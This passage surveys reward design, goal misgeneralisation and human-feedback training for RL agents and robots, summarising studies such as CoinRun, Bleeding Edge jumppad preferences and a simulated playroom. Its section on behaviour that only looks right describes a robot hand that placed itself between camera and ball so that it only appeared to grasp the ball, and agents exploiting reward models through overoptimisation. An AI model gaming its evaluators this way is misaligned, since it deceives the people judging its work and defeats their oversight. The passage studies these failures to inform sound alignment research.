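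A person could coach the robot through a less familiar job, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues then used recordings of the coaching to train a second policy that gives the instructions itself, so the robot can do the whole job without the coach. Here, online human feedback helps the robot with a new task, which ordinary corrections seldom do. But the coach can simply say what to do next because the robot already knows how to carry out many short instructions. If it had never learned to pull a handle, telling it to open the air fryer would probably achieve very little.

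## Which brings agents closer to what people want?

A robot can cope with new objects and instructions and still do something its users never wanted. Success rates often don't show this, because whoever defined success may have left something out.

### Experts who wrote the wrong reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, to write a reward function for a small task. An agent has 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to be fed, meaning it has just eaten, for as many steps as possible.

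Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They also picked a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents in a one-hour session. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants wrote a more elaborate reward, and 53% chose a final reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. The table shows one of these rewards.

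| State | Correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The numbers look sensible as a ranking of the four states, but an agent that learned this reward perfectly would drink forever and never eat if the food and water were nine steps apart, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. On a good trip, the agent walks nine steps to the food, eats for ten steps, gets thirsty and walks nine steps back. The participant's reward for this is roughly 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7, while standing at the water for the same 28 steps earns 8.4.

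Most participants (83%) said they chose reward values based on how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Using the bonus for not being thirsty as the potential in potential-based shaping would have removed the incentive to stay at the water.

Participants couldn't reliably spot the mistake by watching the agents. The food and water moved whenever a participant trained a new agent. When the two were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards were correct, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. A participant who saw mostly the easier adjacent layouts had little reason to doubt a bad reward.

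Trial and error also led people to discard good rewards, because they fitted their rewards to the algorithm and settings they were using. In a study by Booth and colleagues, 22 participants tried several rewards and finished with one that was correct in at least the easiest layouts. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier reward did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the agent was fed for about 138,000 steps over 5,000 training episodes with the earlier reward, and for 1,031 with the final one.

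Participants could revise their rewards after seeing what earlier agents did, but this didn't guarantee that the rewards expressed what they wanted. The study covers only one gridworld, and all but one of the participants were students. But a robot's reward usually has many more than four numbers that could be wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), all eight research teams that described their process had designed rewards by trial and error.

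In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to handle such mistakes. A designer usually has particular training scenarios in mind, so the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted *in those scenarios*. If a robot trained on grass and gravel meets a lake, its reward provides no evidence about water, so the robot plans cautiously instead of assuming that water is harmless. Booth and colleagues' results support this view, since many participants wrote rewards that were right for some layouts and wrong for others.

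A team can also test a reward before relying on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a person's preferences between sets of behaviour agree with those the reward implies. They disagree, for example, when a person would prefer an agent that eats to one that only drinks, but a study participant's reward would rank the one that only drinks higher. The measure can mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they think.

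### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a Procgen game where the player dodges enemies and obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

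In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its reward described. In one experiment's training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward, so more practice on those levels could not have taught the agent which goal was intended.

A success rate can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava rather than a partial grasp of the task. Coins often lie in the path of an agent that is just heading right.

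When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. An agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2% of its total reward by missing coins in those levels, but this was enough for training to favour pursuing the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

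The original study also describes a second kind of ambiguity, in which the agent's choice is harder to call a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered, and only the designer knew which was intended.

Looking inside the agent might not have revealed its goal either. In CoinRun, the critic assigned its highest values to states beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, because its policy had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall.

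Live feedback would probably have missed this failure. A person scoring the agent in the original levels would have seen it collect the coin every time it finished, and would have praised it. To find out what the agent had learned, they would have had to move the coin. Chen and colleagues' robots had a similar fault. They often repeated a familiar task when the instruction changed, and more varied demonstrations made this less common. In both cases, people could have prevented the problem by choosing more informative situations before training.

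### Demonstrations with more than one aim

People who demonstrate a task don't all want the same thing. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies this in *Bleeding Edge*, a team game for consoles. At the start of a match, a player crosses a small island to one of three jumppads, which launch players to different parts of the map. The best choice depends on the player's plans, so recordings of many players include all three.

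The researchers cloned a policy from 9,875 hours of ordinary play. It reached one of three jumppads in 56% of its attempts and chose among them in roughly the same proportions as people did. Further training on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each jumppad, raised the success rate to 89% and spread the choices more evenly. The agent worked well by the standard of behaviour cloning, but it would usually have failed a game designer who wanted a character that always took the left jumppad.

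To make the agent favour one jumppad, the team then used preferences:

1. Record 1,000 attempts by the fine-tuned agent.
2. Compare pairs of attempts. The chosen jumppad beats another jumppad, any jumppad beats none, and a faster attempt beats a slower one of the same kind.
3. Train a reward model on the comparisons, starting from the agent's own network.
4. Let the agent play 9,600 more rounds, about a day of real time, and learn from the reward model's score for each round.

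The agent learned to reach the left jumppad consistently. A program made the comparisons by applying the rule in step 2. Real designers would make mistakes and change their minds, so the experiment shows what preference training can do with a perfectly consistent judge. About 100 comparisons were enough to train a reward model that agreed with the rule more than 90% of the time, and Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many in under an hour.

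Teaching the agent to go right was much harder than teaching it to go left, although the two tasks look equally difficult. After a day of practice, it succeeded only about 40% of the time. Of the fine-tuned agent's attempts that reached the right jumppad, only 1% had begun at the starting points on the right-hand side. The agent started there in half of its rounds, and in those it almost never did what the judge rewarded. When it was first trained to imitate the best-scoring 20% of the recorded attempts and then practised, it could go right as reliably as left.

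So a preference can select a behaviour that the demonstrations contain, but it can do little if the agent never shows that behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that the preference had to come after the agent's attempts. A designer could express the same preference before training by cloning only the 100 human recordings that end at the left jumppad. Comparing the two approaches would help test whether the timing matters.

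### Human judgements in a simulated house

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) reports the largest test with real people. In a simulated 3D playroom, a person gives an agent instructions, such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", or asks it questions, and the agent tries to respond. Nobody could write a reward that covers everything people might ask.

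The team first trained an agent to imitate recordings of pairs of people. People then gave the agent instructions, and raters watched recordings of these sessions and marked moments of progress or error. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per five-minute episode. The episodes would total about 30,000 hours if they all ran to full length, although raters could skim.

Two free-form episodes are too different to compare fairly, so the team applied the Bradley-Terry model to two moments in the *same* episode. If a rater marked progress between them, the reward model learned to give the later moment a higher utility U, and if the rater marked an error, a lower one. The agent's reward at each step was the change in utility:

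$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Here x_t is everything the agent has seen and heard up to step t. If picking up the right toy raises U from 0.2 to 0.7, the agent gets a reward of 0.5. If it then drops the toy and U falls back to 0.2, it gets a reward of -0.5. Repeating the two actions therefore adds no net reward, as long as the model's estimates fall as much as they rise.

A new agent started from the cloned policy and was trained with this reward while continuing to imitate people. When people gave it instructions live and judged the results, they rated 89% of its interactions successful. This was about 93% of the rate for people in the same role, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent that learned only by cloning did significantly worse. In a separate test on difficult recorded requests, even a cloned agent more than twice as large did significantly worse than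 the agent trained with the reward.

On a simpler test of placing one object next to another, cloning stopped helping after about 700,000 updates. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

The team also trained agents with exact, hand-coded rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on the requests people had made. Human judgements covered far more kinds of request than the hand-coded rewards did, so the result is as much evidence for broad coverage as for human judgement.

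The main result also doesn't show the value of live feedback, because raters judged recordings of earlier sessions, and the new agent practised with a finished reward model and a replay of the human's instructions. Its gain over cloning combines the effects of a different human signal, a different learning rule and much more human work.

One smaller experiment came closer to testing the effect of timing. For requests to build towers, the team collected judgements on the cloned agent and trained a better one, then repeated both steps with the new agent. Each round improved the results, and the second agent scored higher than people did on the team's test. But the second reward model learned from about 121,000 episodes and the first from 55,000, so either fresh judgements or extra data could explain the second round's improvement.

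The team expects fresh judgements to matter because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. It also warns that raters tend to notice what just happened. If an agent must knock over a tower to reach the block someone asked for, raters may mark that as an error, and the agent may learn never to do it.

### Behaviour that only looks right

Human feedback can reward behavior that looks right but isn't. In an early use of Christiano and colleagues' method, people judged videos to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges were sincere, and more comparisons from the same camera might have strengthened the habit. Adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge fixed the problem, and a designer can provide such cues before anyone gives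 feedback.

A reward model can also lead the agent astray, because practice steers the agent towards whatever the model scores most highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. The predicted reward can then keep rising while the behaviour gets worse, which is called *overoptimisation*. Suppose a reward model for the memory-card task scores 995 of 1,000 test clips correctly but wrongly gives a score of 1 to the other five, which end with a half-seated card. Its average error is only 0.005, yet a policy that half-seats the card every time would get a perfect predicted score and never complete the task.

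Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) show mathematically in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on its test data and still produce a policy far from the best one, usually because training the policy changes which behaviours are common. They also prove that a sufficiently low test error rules out a very bad policy, but an error that seems low may not be low enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) concludes that a substitute reward must meet demanding conditions to be safe to optimise. It suggests using learned rewards to help learn a policy rather than treating them as full statements of what people want.

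The timing of human input has its clearest effect on alignment. Christiano and colleagues' agents did worse when all the comparisons came early, and Ibarz and colleagues' new agents exploited reward models that nobody was updating any more. Someone who keeps judging the current policy can see a half-seated card and mark it as a failure.

Recent robots have the same problem, as *CriticHack* showed in 2026 with its wrong-drawer failures. Human labels on a robot's own attempts can also correct fine details, such as which way the collar faced in π\*0.6's T-shirt test, although some live corrections may also have helped. Neither study compared early judgements with late ones.

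### Whose preferences?

Preferences are harder to use when the judges want different things. If 60% of people prefer a fast robot and 40% a careful one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the fast behaviour a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An agent that maximises reward will then be fast every time, ignoring the 40% who prefer a careful robot. Behaviour cloning from the same people's demonstrations would produce a robot that is fast in about 60% of attempts and careful in the rest, so nobody could predict how it would behave on a given attempt.

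Some disagreement comes from confusion about the task. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) hired about 100 people with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips. They tested three procedures on a simulated left turn in traffic. The first gave judges only a description of the task. The second added five examples with an expert's explanation, and the third also discarded labels from people who did badly on test questions. Each step improved accuracy, and the last reached 98% agreement with the experts.

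However, the experts were the researchers. Filtering removes people who disagree with them, whether those people misunderstood what counts as a safe turn or weigh caution against speed differently. It helps in the first case, but it can't determine whether caution should matter more than speed.

The filtered judgements were still useful. Yuan and colleagues trained driving policies on fixed recordings, using the same learning algorithm with three sources of reward, including a written reward with eight components and a reward model trained on a program's preferences. The table gives success rates.

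| Driving task | Written reward | Program's preferences | People's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cut-in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Training on people's preferences worked as well as the written reward on average and much better on the left turn. The resulting policy also drove more conservatively and followed the rules more closely, which the researchers considered nearer to what people intend. These preferences were an offline human prior, since all the clips came from existing datasets, yet they reflected something missing from the eight written components.

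### Changing an agent's style with ten recordings

A team can also add recorded preferences after reinforcement learning has finished. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, start with an agent that already scores well and try to change its style. Their method, ALIGN-GAP, is meant for games where players might want an opponent that is cautious, hurried or keen on collecting things. It uses ten recorded episodes in the desired style:

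1. Train a reward model R to give the recordings higher scores than the agent's own behaviour.
2. Subtract what the agent would have scored anyway. If τ is a stretch of new behaviour, τ′ has the same states but the actions the original agent would have taken:

$$R_{\text{cal}}(\tau) = R(\tau) - R(\tau')$$

3. Practise with a mixture of the game's reward and this new one, and raise α gradually from 0 to 1:

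$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{game}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{cal}}$$

If the reward model scores an action 0.9 and the original agent's action would have scored 0.2, the new action gets a reward of 0.7. If the original agent would have done the same thing, the new action gets no reward, so the reward concentrates on what the agent has yet to learn. Step 3 changes the reward gradually because a sudden switch can make an agent forget how to play.

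In one test, a simulated running robot had to adopt a target style in which moving forward was not a goal. On the ordinary running task, the original agent scored 103 and the target scored 2. After ordinary fine-tuning, with the recordings making up half of each batch, the agent still ran and scored about 102 points above the target. ALIGN-GAP came within 1 point of the target. Across three simulated bodies with four styles each, ALIGN-GAP came closest to the target style in 10 of 12 cases, and it beat the other fine-tuning methods on 17 of 21 tasks overall.

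The learning rule accounted for much of the difference. In another style for the same robot, an agent that practised directly on the reward model finished 105 points below the target, while ALIGN-GAP, using the same recordings, finished within 1 point of it.

Programs produced these recordings, although Liu, Fu and colleagues describe them as human data. For the simulated bodies, the team trained programs to stand in for people with different tastes. The Atari recordings came from a public collection of play by learning agents. People did help check the results, and their rankings of the methods agreed well with the automatic ones (a correlation of 0.87).

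ALIGN-GAP is therefore evidence that an agent can take on a style from very little recorded behaviour, without live feedback. The recordings are still an offline human prior, even though the agent uses them late. No version of the agent received live judgements, so we don't know whether those would have worked better. Real players would be less consistent than the programs, which could cause problems because the reward model learns to score everything in the recordings above what the agent does. If a cautious player falls into a pit in one of the ten episodes, the agent may learn to copy the fall.
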